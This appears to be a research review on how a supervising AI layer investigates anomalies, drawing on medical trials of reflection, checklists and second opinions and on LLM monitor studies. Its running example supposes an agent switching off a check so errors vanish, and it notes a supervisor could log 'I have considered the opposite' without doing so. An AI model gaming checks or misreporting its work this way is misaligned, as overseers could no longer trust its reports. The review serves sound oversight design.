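|---|---|---|---|
| Successful fix | The error count fell to zero | Someone or something edited a check during the run | A record of a deployment |
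| Broken logging | The count fell to zero; the logging broke last week | Routine entries from the same night reached the log | Warnings from the logging software |
| Check switched off | The count fell to zero; the check's configuration changed | The other checks stayed on, and they usually find errors too | A step in the agent's trace that made the edit |

Each explanation has evidence against it. The last row is the most informative, because switching off one check shouldn't bring the count to zero if the other checks usually find errors too. The layer should therefore add a fourth explanation, such as two faults at once.

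The last column can change the ranking considerably. Suppose a real fix would leave no deployment record only 10% of the time, and the other two explanations would never leave one. After the layer found the edit, the probabilities were 0.33 for the fix, 0.24 for broken logging and 0.43 for the switched-off check. Multiplying them by 0.1, 1 and 1, then rescaling them to add up to 1, gives 0.05, 0.34 and 0.61. This update is valid only if the layer has looked for the record. If it never opened the deployment log, the absence of a record from its notes is not evidence for or against any of the explanations.

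### Trials that found a benefit

*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 61 final-year medical students in Brazil diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions. The students had 30 seconds to give a first diagnosis. For the next three and a half minutes, 33 of them listed the visual features for and against that diagnosis and each of two alternatives, while the other 28 looked for medical terms in a word puzzle. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis.

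The students who reflected got 49.7% of the final diagnoses right, and the puzzle group got 38.4%. But the reflecting group had started ahead, with 46.0% against 40.5%. Its accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points while the puzzle group's fell by 2.1, so reflection seems to have improved accuracy by about 6 points, roughly half of the final gap. Even this estimate is shaky, because the experimenters assigned whole clinical rotations to each condition instead of randomising individual students.

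Reflection did not detectably improve calibration. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 15 points among students who reflected and by 20 among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. On the six hardest photographs, the reflecting students were 59% confident and 23% correct, and the other group was overconfident by almost the same amount. Costa Filho and colleagues suggest that students lacked the knowledge to diagnose these conditions or to realise that they were wrong. A supervising layer that fills in the table could likewise become more accurate but stay overconfident.

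To find out which kind of reflection works best, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020), in *Think Twice*, recruited 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss internal medicine exam. They diagnosed eight difficult written cases, working as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. After each diagnosis they saw the case again, with one of four sets of instructions. Scores ran from 0 to 1:

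| Instructions for the second look | First score | Final score | Average time on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 seconds |
| List findings for the diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 seconds |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 seconds |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 seconds |

The average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, and the gains did not differ significantly between groups. Mamede and colleagues conclude that returning to the case was enough to help. However, the physicians without instructions gained only 0.02, compared with 0.06 for those who listed findings for and against. The experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. It also had no group that spent the extra time on something else, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time after a hurried first answer.

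None of the four groups had to consider alternative diagnoses, so nobody carried out the full procedure. Mamede and colleagues cite earlier trials of the full procedure in which accuracy on complex cases rose by 40% or more, but they consider it too slow for ordinary practice because physicians spent five to seven minutes reflecting on each case. An LLM could fill in the same table much faster, so speed is less of an obstacle for a supervising layer.

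### Trials that found little or none

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) gave four written cases to 186 students in Ireland. One group wrote down only a first impression. The others listed evidence for and against their first diagnosis, then considered either two or six alternatives. Those asked for six came up with only three on average.

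| | First impression only | Two alternatives | Six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 47% | 70% | 72% |

The students who reflected changed 30 diagnoses from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. Reflection often brought the right diagnosis to mind, but the students couldn't reliably recognise it. (The comparison in the last row flatters reflection, because the first group could name only one diagnosis.)

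In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015), 47 Canadian residents diagnosed 16 written cases, then were told to reconsider all the evidence and could change their answers. They weren't given a procedure for doing this. They changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, and their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2, a gain that was statistically significant but too small to matter much. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each case the second time, compared with 97 the first time, so the study mostly tested a quick second look.

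The residents had some idea of where they had gone wrong. The diagnoses they changed had initially scored 0.64 on average, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. They fully corrected 16 incorrect or partly correct diagnoses and made only three correct ones worse, but they left most of their errors unchanged.

Teaching the procedure doesn't ensure that physicians will use it. Kuhn and colleagues had 28 general practice residents in the Netherlands study worked examples and then explain the method on video. In most of the usable videos, the residents described it perfectly. One to three weeks later, these residents scored 0.59 on four new cases, compared with 0.51 for 28 residents who had only practised diagnosing. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. When they thought aloud, the two groups devoted similar shares of their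 reasoning to contrary evidence, missing findings and alternatives (31% and 29%). A developer can avoid this problem by requiring the supervising layer to produce the table each time.

### What the reviews found

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) reviewed 44 studies of ways to improve diagnostic decisions and found a pooled effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If this is measured in standard deviations, as such figures usually are, the average person who reflected did better than about 65% of those who didn't. In the dermatology experiment, an effect of this size would be about 5 percentage points.

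Their search covered studies published up to 2016, so it missed the negative result from Ireland. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) pooled 26 studies of tools meant for use at work and estimated that the tools bring small improvements. Those tools include more than structured reflection, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of Mamede's procedure alone.

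Before their Irish trial, Lambe and colleagues reviewed the field and found guided reflection the most consistently successful approach, based on five studies. Mamede was an author of four of them. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a procedure also needs to succeed when tested by people who didn't develop it, and guided reflection failed such a test in the Irish trial.

### Why the results differ

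Case difficulty explains some of the variation. Reflection can correct a wrong diagnosis, but it can also spoil a right one. Let *a* be the share of first diagnoses that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that reflection corrects, and *s* the share of right ones that it spoils. The change in accuracy is:

(1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

In the Canadian experiment, initial accuracy, *a*, was 41% (309/745), counting partly correct answers as wrong. The residents corrected 3.7% of their wrong diagnoses and changed 1.0% of their right ones to wrong ones, so accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points. At the same rates, a second look would lower the accuracy of anyone whose first diagnoses were right more than about 79% of the time. That threshold is rough because only three diagnoses changed from right to wrong, but it shows why reflection can help more on hard cases.

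Difficulty can't explain the Irish result, though, since those students got more than half of their first diagnoses wrong and still didn't benefit from reflection. They may have lacked the knowledge to judge the alternatives they thought of. In the earlier experiment with distracting clues, working methodically helped residents but not students. The Brazilian students did benefit, so knowledge of the particular diseases may matter more than seniority.

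Access to the case could matter too, because physicians need to go back to it to notice a finding they overlooked. Mamede and colleagues cite an experiment in which reflection helped only when physicians could review the case. Monteiro and colleagues tested this by showing half of the residents the full case again and the other half only the main complaint and a photograph. Those with the full case changed more diagnoses (38 against 22) but were no more accurate. However, they can't have reread much in so little time.

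Finally, the trials used different comparison groups. The Brazilian comparison group did a puzzle, so the trial can't show whether the lists helped or whether any extra thought about the photographs would have worked as well. Lambe and colleagues suspect that their comparison group was already reasoning carefully, because students tend to be more analytical than experienced physicians and nobody had rushed them. That might have hidden a benefit of reflection when the groups were compared, but the students who reflected also gave worse diagnoses afterward than in their own first impressions.

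Reflection therefore seems most likely to help a diagnostician who missed something, can go back and look for it, and knows enough to recognise what it means.

### Reconsidering with and without new evidence

In all of these trials, participants reconsidered facts they had already seen. Under Bayes' rule, rereading the same facts shouldn't change a correctly calculated probability, so reconsidering helps only if the first attempt missed or misjudged something. New evidence can change which explanation is most likely even if the first attempt was flawless. Asking a supervising layer "Are you sure?" gives it no new evidence about the payments, but running a test does.

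Early research found that LLMs were poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback. They often repeated their mistakes and sometimes abandoned correct answers. Self-correction is hard partly because a model that is right 95% of the time has 19 correct answers it could spoil for every wrong one it could fix, so it needs to be very selective about what it changes.

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models can correct more of their errors than they do, and leniency towards their own work may be part of the reason. Adding the word "Wait" helped open models correct many more of the errors in their own output.

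But in Song's test, a repeat review in the same session did worse than a single review. Models may also be bad at choosing which answers to reopen if, as Kumaran found, their stated confidence reflects their commitment to an answer more than its correctness.

New evidence has clearer benefits. On TraceElephant, a model was somewhat better at finding the faulty step when it could rerun parts of a failed run. But new evidence helps only if the model uses it, and in OncoRounds, models often kept a wrong first diagnosis even as more patient information became available.

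None of these experiments had a supervising layer fill in Mamede's table, so it is uncertain whether the table would help one. The layer could use it mainly to decide what to test, since it can gather new evidence, for example by submitting deliberately wrong payments to test the logging. The Irish students had no way to get another test result, even though they often had the right diagnosis on their list.

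### The Station experiment

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested a different kind of reflection together with a supervisor. They used Station, a simulated research community in which six AI agents choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. In one task, the agents investigated whether a game-playing AI makes internal plans. A paper had already answered this question, so Du and Chung withheld it, divided its main findings into 11 parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

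They had added two mechanisms to Station. The first made each established agent stop every 50 rounds and review its own work from the viewpoint of an outside human expert. Some prompts asked whether the agent had read too much into its results or changed direction too quickly. The second was a Supervisor, an agent that approved the others' research proposals and kept each agent on its chosen direction for at least 60 rounds.

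With both mechanisms, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of the findings (about 8.3 of 11). With neither, they recovered 57.9% (about 6.4). Each figure comes from three runs of this one task. The drop was especially large for findings that required the agents to build on earlier results, such as using what they had learned about the game-playing AI's plans to change its behaviour.

Because Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, we can't tell from the drop of 18 percentage points how much reflection contributed. Removing the Supervisor could account for the whole drop, or the two mechanisms might work only in combination. Research projects lasted an average of 67.0 rounds with both mechanisms and 55.5 without them, and the Supervisor's 60-round rule could explain that difference by itself.

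Some evidence suggests that reflection affected the agents' work. One agent had been studying how the game-playing AI processed walls and corridors, which had little to do with planning. After reflecting, it applied the same method to the boxes that the AI had to move, which were relevant to planning. Agents followed 71.7% of 92 reflections with experiments that deepened or tested their existing line of research, but they might have done so anyway, and the Supervisor was also telling them to stay on course.

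Besides making agents reconsider their own work, the reflection step in effect gave five of the six a second opinion from another model. Those five ran on Gemini or Claude, while GPT-5.5 wrote all the reflections. The prompts covered research habits and priorities but did not require the lists of evidence in Mamede's procedure.

To isolate the effect of reflection, researchers would need to run Station with neither mechanism, with each one alone, and with both. They would also need a version in which each agent's own model writes its reflections. Du and Chung leave separate tests of the mechanisms to future work.

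The Supervisor would also be a poor model for a layer that explains anomalies. It was instructed to reject almost all early requests to change direction, even after negative results. That may help researchers who give up on hard questions too soon, but a supervising layer that protected its first explanation this way would keep defending the successful fix as the explanation after finding the edited configuration.

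## Warnings, checklists and fixed procedures

Developers would often prefer something simpler than a table of evidence, such as an extra line in the supervising layer's instructions. In the payment case, one line could warn against premature closure. Another could prompt the layer with "What else could this be?" before it closes a case. A third could list possible causes of an error count of zero, such as broken logging, a switched-off check or a night without payments, and where to look for evidence of each. The first is a warning about bias, the second is a general prompt, and only the third contains information specific to payments. Developers can go further and fix the steps of the investigation in advance.

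### Teaching students about biases

*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested a 90-minute seminar for final-year medical students in Canada. The seminar taught 145 students to recognise and counter search satisficing and availability bias, while 46 others used the time for private study. More than three weeks later, all of them diagnosed six test cases. Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, such as a dislocated finger on an X-ray that also showed a broken hand bone. Two had no second diagnosis, and two had an uncommon cause that resembled a common one.

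| | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Reported a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The middle row suggests why a warning about stopping too soon might not help. Most students were already willing to name a second problem, but they couldn't tell when there was one.

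The trial wasn't randomised, and it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The two groups may have differed from the start, since the trained students also did better on cases with only one diagnosis (77% against 55%).

Teaching people about biases has sometimes reduced errors. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors on cases about bipolar disorder in children. But *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), a review by Norman and colleagues, concludes that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while reorganising their knowledge has small, consistent benefits. The training in Brazil, where residents learned which findings distinguish similar diseases, fits that conclusion.

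Warnings can affect AI models, though not always helpfully. In one experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, models learned how an everyday situation had turned out and then estimated how likely that outcome had been beforehand. An instruction to set the outcome aside lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high reasoning setting, by 0.9. But with the instruction, these two models and GPT-6.1 Sol all rated the outcomes as slightly less likely than when they hadn't been told what happened. The instruction may have made them overcorrect, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

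### The SLOW prompts

In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a set of general prompts called SLOW, which stands for "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". Doctors and medical students diagnosed ten online cases designed to trigger biases, and half the participants had to work through the prompts after each case.

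People who used SLOW got an average of 2.8 cases right, and the others got 3.1. The confidence interval for the effect of SLOW runs from about one case worse to half a case better. This is weak evidence, because only about 75 of the 300 people who started gave usable answers, and O'Sullivan and Schofield had wanted 168.

In separate interviews, doctors who tried SLOW thought it made them more careful and accurate. O'Sullivan and Schofield also judged that it led to safer treatment plans, which the trial didn't measure. They warn that their own confirmation bias could lead them to explain away the trial's result.

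The group that used SLOW took only slightly longer than the other group, 25 minutes in total compared with 23. The difference was about 11 seconds per case and could be due to chance. Some participants may have clicked through the prompts without thinking. An AI supervisor could similarly write "I have considered the opposite" in its log without having done so, which would look reassuring to readers.

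A general prompt such as "Sure?" also can't supply missing knowledge. Only one participant in the trial solved the case about base rates, which required a calculation, and that person wasn't using SLOW.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

A list of candidate diagnoses does supply some knowledge. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to three groups. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, and could choose from 30 tests. The first group gave only a final diagnosis. The second also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The third did the same with a list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness, which contained the right diagnosis for three of the six patients. The researchers had warned these students that the right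 diagnosis might not be on the list.

| | Final diagnosis correct | Average confidence (out of 100) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to write down and rank diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

The general prompt made no clear difference. The list raised accuracy by 26 percentage points when it included the right diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy was six points lower than with no help, though that drop could be due to chance. Students became more confident with either list, even though the incomplete one didn't make them more accurate.

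Taking these averages at face value, an incomplete list can still be worth having. If it contains the right diagnosis in a share *q* of cases, accuracy is:

0.75*q* + 0.43(1 − *q*)

This exceeds 49% once *q* is above about 0.19. However, a real list would mostly omit rare diagnoses, and an incomplete list might do more harm in those cases than it did in these fairly typical ones.

Other trials of specific checklists have been less encouraging. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) compared a checklist of biases with a checklist of medical knowledge for reading electrocardiograms. Neither reduced errors overall, though they may have helped novices. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, a checklist for spotting signs of sudden-death risk in children's electrocardiograms did not significantly improve paediatricians' performance. Lists of candidate diagnoses also made no significant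 difference to trainee oral surgeons in *Diagnostic Errors*.

Zwaan and Staal reviewed this research in 2020 for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They found content checklists more promising than general ones, but thought the evidence was thin and neither kind was ready for clinical use. The later review that pooled 26 studies of reasoning tools also found only small improvements.

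### Letting the model choose what to inspect

Developers of AI agents for root cause analysis often build their knowledge into a fixed procedure. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five such agents with three simple set-ups on 90 faults from eight public datasets, and counted how often the first answer named the faulty component. The models were GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

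| Set-up | How it investigates | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a general coding agent | The model writes its own analysis code | 77% |
| SQL agent | The model writes its own database queries | 73% |
| Single call | The model receives evidence selected by rules and answers once | 65% |
| FoA | The model follows one of 12 written procedures | 53% |
| RCAgent | The model investigates, with some fixed analysis steps | 49% |
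| RCA-Agent | A controller directs the work but never sees the data | 43% |
| DecompRCA | The model ranks up to 15 candidates chosen by a program | 29% |
| mABC | Several agents follow the chain of calls from an alert and vote | 16% |

The best purely statistical method, NSigma, scored 39%. The gap between Codex and the SQL agent is smaller than it looks, because Bi and colleagues didn't run Codex on Haiku, one of the weaker models. On Luna, the two were almost equal. DecompRCA was the cheapest and fastest method but was less accurate than NSigma. For every run of a hand-built agent that beat NSigma, there was a more accurate simple set-up that cost no more, and one that took no longer.

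One of the faults shows how a fixed procedure can miss the cause. In an online shop, the shopping cart could no longer reach the inventory service. The cart's errors rose and its logs filled with refused connections to inventory, but the inventory service reported no errors because it was receiving no requests. The SQL agent searched the logs, found the refusals and confirmed that requests to inventory had stopped. FoA picked a general procedure with no step for reading logs, and blamed the cart. mABC also stopped at the cart, because it compared only services that were still receiving calls.

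NSigma missed the fault because it gives high scores only to measurements that rise. It ranked the collapse in inventory's requests 372nd out of 373. In the payment case, a supervising layer with the same rule would also miss an error count that falls to zero.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to FoA. FoA uses the type of fault to choose a procedure, and its designers assumed the alert would state it. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have given away the answer. FoA also did best on one of the eight datasets, with 72% against 67% for Codex.

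The results don't prove that fixed steps caused the lower accuracy. Among the hand-built agents, those with a larger share of fixed steps weren't consistently worse, and some failures had other causes. RCA-Agent, for example, discarded tool outputs that were too long. A better test would remove the fixed steps from one agent and leave everything else the same. The results are also indirect evidence about supervising layers, though inspecting logs and measurements is a large part of what such a layer would do.

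### When the cause is not among the candidates

DecompRCA's shortlist contained the true cause in only 57.8% of cases. The model could choose only from that shortlist, so even a perfect model would have been right less often than the models that received rule-selected evidence in a single call. The shortlist lacked the true cause in about three-fifths of the cases DecompRCA got wrong. When the true cause was on the list, the model ranked it first about half the time.

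The students in Berlin could give a diagnosis that wasn't on their list, and 43% still found the right one when the list left it out. By the formula above, a list with the same coverage as DecompRCA's would raise their accuracy from 49% to about 61%. So an incomplete list is much more harmful if the diagnostician can't go beyond it.

Coverage can also vary between systems. Bi and colleagues' version of DecompRCA found the cause in 56% of the cases from one collection of datasets and in none of the 11 cases from two others. A developer who tested it only on the first collection would have had little warning that it could fail on the others.

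Bi and colleagues suggest giving models procedures as optional guidance, but they didn't test this. In the payment case, the guidance could include instructions for finding the configuration history and testing the logging. The supervising layer would still be free to look elsewhere and propose a cause that isn't on the list.

### Reminders during reasoning

A warning may work better if it arrives while the mistake is happening. In *SOMA*, Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a fast model, Jev, monitor a slower model's reasoning. After roughly every 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Jev estimated the probability that the reasoning showed a particular fault. The researchers tested two faults: rechecking an answer without a specific doubt, and trying to answer a question after noticing that necessary information was missing.

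SOMA inserts a reminder the first time Jev's estimate, *p*, exceeds 0.5. It then keeps a running score, *S*, which starts at 0 and changes after each later estimate:

*S* ← max(0, *S* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)))

If the score reaches a threshold, SOMA ends the reasoning and steers the model to a final answer or a refusal. For one model, the threshold was 4 on questions with missing or contradictory information. An estimate of 0.8 adds about 1.4 to the score, and an estimate of 0.2 subtracts the same amount, so three estimates of 0.8 in a row after the reminder would trigger a takeover. The score counts each estimate as separate evidence even though Jev rereads much of the same text each time, so it can overstate the strength of the evidence. Choosing the threshold on practice questions partly allows for this.

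SOMA cut the reasoning text by 36% for Qwen3-8B and 16% for a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, without lowering average accuracy. On the questions that had no proper answer, it also made both models decline more often:

| | Qwen3-8B alone | With SOMA | DeepSeek-derived model alone | With SOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable questions | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| Declined answerable questions | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
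| Answered answerable questions correctly | 88.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 80.7% |

The reminders did little to make the models decline unanswerable questions. When Qian and colleagues switched off the takeovers on a subset of the questions, reminders raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen declined only from 72% to 74%. For the other model, the share fell from 36% to 32%. Takeovers without reminders worked about as well as the full system. Reminders alone did help with unnecessary rechecking, cutting Qwen's reasoning by 16%.

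The reminder's wording may explain part of this. For unanswerable questions, it asked the model to check again whether it had everything it needed, but didn't tell it to decline if it hadn't. Handler and colleagues' safety prompt did tell models when to abstain, and the models answered far fewer of the altered exam questions. In Qian and colleagues' own tests, a prompt meant to encourage abstention raised Qwen's abstention rate from 70.5% to 82.2%, but also reduced correct answers to 80.1%.

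A developer could write a similar monitor for a supervising layer that has noted the edited configuration but is writing a report that credits a successful fix anyway. Nobody has tested this, and both models in the experiment were small. The monitor could also catch only faults that are visible in the text. If the layer never considered that the logging might be broken, its reasoning may contain no sign of the omission.

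### Asking for five estimates

Some people make better estimates when they guess more than once and average the results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested a version of this by asking models for five estimates in one response, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average.

The effects differed by model. On questions with an irrelevant random number as an anchor, Qwen3-8B's anchoring score fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. A score of 0 means that the anchor has no effect, and 1 means that estimates move fully with it. In another task, models learned that something had happened and then gave its probability, which should have been 100%. Asking for five estimates increased GPT-OSS-120B's average error by about 10 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4.

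Of the study's 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, or in either direction where none was predicted. Some of the tests addressed questions other than whether the method worked, such as whether a bias existed at all, so 11 out of 45 isn't the method's success rate.

In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights raised three measures of error by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a simple average changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. So the request itself changed the models' estimates, and a developer who adds a step that seems harmless to a supervisor's instructions needs to test its effect on the model the supervisor uses.

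### False alarms, delay and easy cases

A safeguard that helps on hard cases can do harm on easy ones. The AHRQ review describes a trial in which a list of candidate diagnoses improved accuracy on difficult cases but a general checklist didn't. On easy cases, checklists lowered accuracy; like a second look, they can turn right answers into wrong ones.

Checklists don't always increase false alarms. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists assessed written cases using either checklists of diagnostic criteria or open judgment. For a patient with an anxiety disorder, therapists using open judgment had about five times higher odds of adding a false second diagnosis, relative to giving only the correct one. But for a patient with depression, therapists using checklists were much more likely to give no diagnosis. A developer who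 measured only false alarms would have overlooked those missed diagnoses.

Whether more caution is worthwhile also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. With SOMA, Qwen declined 16.7 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered 3.8 points fewer of the others. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, SOMA helps only when more than about 18.5% of questions are unanswerable, and in the experiment half were. A supervising layer that can explain nearly all of its anomalies might do worse with the same settings.

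The students in Berlin took 30% to 45% longer with a list than without help. An AI supervisor may read a list in seconds, but the tests the list calls for can still be slow or expensive. In the payment case, requiring the $100 check on nights when the chance of a fault is 1% would cost on average $20 a night more than it saved. Reading the configuration history costs almost nothing, so the layer could do that every night and run the $100 check only when the chance of a fault is high enough to justify it.

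## Second opinions and independent checks

A supervising layer can also ask for other opinions. In the payment case, a developer could have three reviewers read the trace and decide separately whether there is a fault. The extra opinions help mainly when the reviewers don't all make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of faults and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases without one. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses a fault only when at least two of them miss it:

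3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Now suppose that half the time all three share one judgment, perhaps because they read the same misleading alert. At those times three reviewers are no better than one, so the majority misses:

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.216 = 0.258

The developer could instead let any one reviewer raise the alarm. The same method gives these results:

| | One reviewer | Three, independent | Three, sharing a judgment half the time |
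|---|---|---|---|
| Faults missed, majority vote | 30% | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| Faults missed, any one can raise the alarm | 30% | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| False alarms, majority vote | 10% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| False alarms, any one can raise the alarm | 10% | 27.1% | 18.6% |

When reviewers share their judgments, a majority vote loses half its benefit. Sharing does more harm when any one reviewer can raise the alarm, because misses rise sixfold. Letting any reviewer raise the alarm still misses fewer faults than a vote, but it produces more false alarms. It suits the payment case if an alarm only triggers the $100 check, but not if every alarm halts payments at a cost of $2,000.

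### Pooling physicians' diagnoses

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) pooled answers from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where physicians and medical students solve teaching cases. The 2,069 users worked alone and ranked their diagnoses. The researchers combined their lists by giving each person's first diagnosis 1 point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point, then adding up the points for each diagnosis. A group was counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among its top three.

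Individuals were right on 62.5% of the 1,572 cases and groups of nine on 85.6%. Most of the gain came from the first few extra opinions, and groups of two were already 12.5 percentage points ahead of individuals. Pairs of non-specialists also beat individual specialists working in their own field (77.7% against 66.3%), though on only 166 cases.

The scoring could explain part of this, since someone who lists one diagnosis gets one guess, while a pooled list contains three. But groups of nine still led by 19.7 points when the researchers counted only one diagnosis per person and one per group.

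*Comparative Accuracy* relied on physicians to decide whether two differently worded diagnoses meant the same disease. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* argues that this is slow and leaves room for disagreement, and uses software to match diagnoses instead. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, report that pooling diagnoses also helps among general practitioners.

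Voting can reduce both kinds of error at once, as in the table above. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) found that combining radiologists' independent decisions on mammograms caught more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women than single radiologists did.

### Combining physicians with AI models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, added five LLMs to the pool, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They used 2,133 cases and 40,762 diagnoses by physicians from the same website. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one physician to any of the models improved accuracy, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

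Combining physicians' and models' diagnoses worked because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians had listed it in 55% to 65%. When both members of a pair were wrong, two models were more likely to have given the same wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were.

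Current models would probably leave fewer errors for physicians to correct. The website's editors may also have left out very rare and very ordinary cases, so Zöller and colleagues treat the gains they measured as an upper bound for ordinary practice. The study combined the answers with a formula, whereas a physician who sees a model's answer first may simply adopt it.

This suggests that a human reviewer may add more to a supervising layer than another model would. But the physicians had trained for years in diagnosing disease, and few people have comparable experience with agent faults.

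### When the second reader can see the first decision

In many European screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,119,191 women in England, where some centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision and others hid it.

At women's first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no problem, the second recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. Second readers seem to have sometimes copied a decision to recall a woman, but not a decision to clear her.

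All the centres had a third reader or a panel settle disagreements. After that step, hiding the first reader's decision from the second made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. Centres that hid it recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% against 4.16%). This may reflect other differences between centres, because their first readers, who saw no earlier decision, also recalled fewer women.

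Independence mattered more in a Dutch programme that Cooper and colleagues discuss. The programme had no such step and referred a woman if either reader was concerned. It detected 83% of cancers when second readers worked blind and 76% when they didn't, but blind reading also led to more biopsies that found no cancer. The arithmetic implies the same trade-off when any one reviewer can raise the alarm.

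AI can improve screening without being an independent reader. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and helped them detect cancers.

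| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI support was not substantially worse. The radiologists also had less reading to do. But the trial tested sorting the examinations and helping radiologists read them only in combination, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

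*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that came closer to an independent check. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a suspicious mammogram to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This method did better than conventional reading.

### Suggestions before the first diagnosis

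A second opinion can also come too late. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients and could ask for any information they wanted. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. A second group gave a diagnosis, then saw which other possibilities their questions hadn't ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their diagnosis. The control group saw no list.

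Accuracy was 69% with the early list, 65% with the late list and 63% with no list. Only the early list was significantly better than no list. The confidence intervals for the early and late lists overlap (66% to 73% and 62% to 70%), so this doesn't prove that early lists work better than late ones.

The explanation Kostopoulou and colleagues give is still plausible. Physicians think of a few diagnoses within seconds, and these affect what they ask and how they interpret the answers. Later advice has to overcome the diagnosis they already favour, and may rest on information influenced by it. However, neither group given a list gathered detectably more or less information than the control group. The conditions also favoured the early list, which always contained the right diagnosis. In the Berlin experiment, a list without the right diagnosis didn't help.

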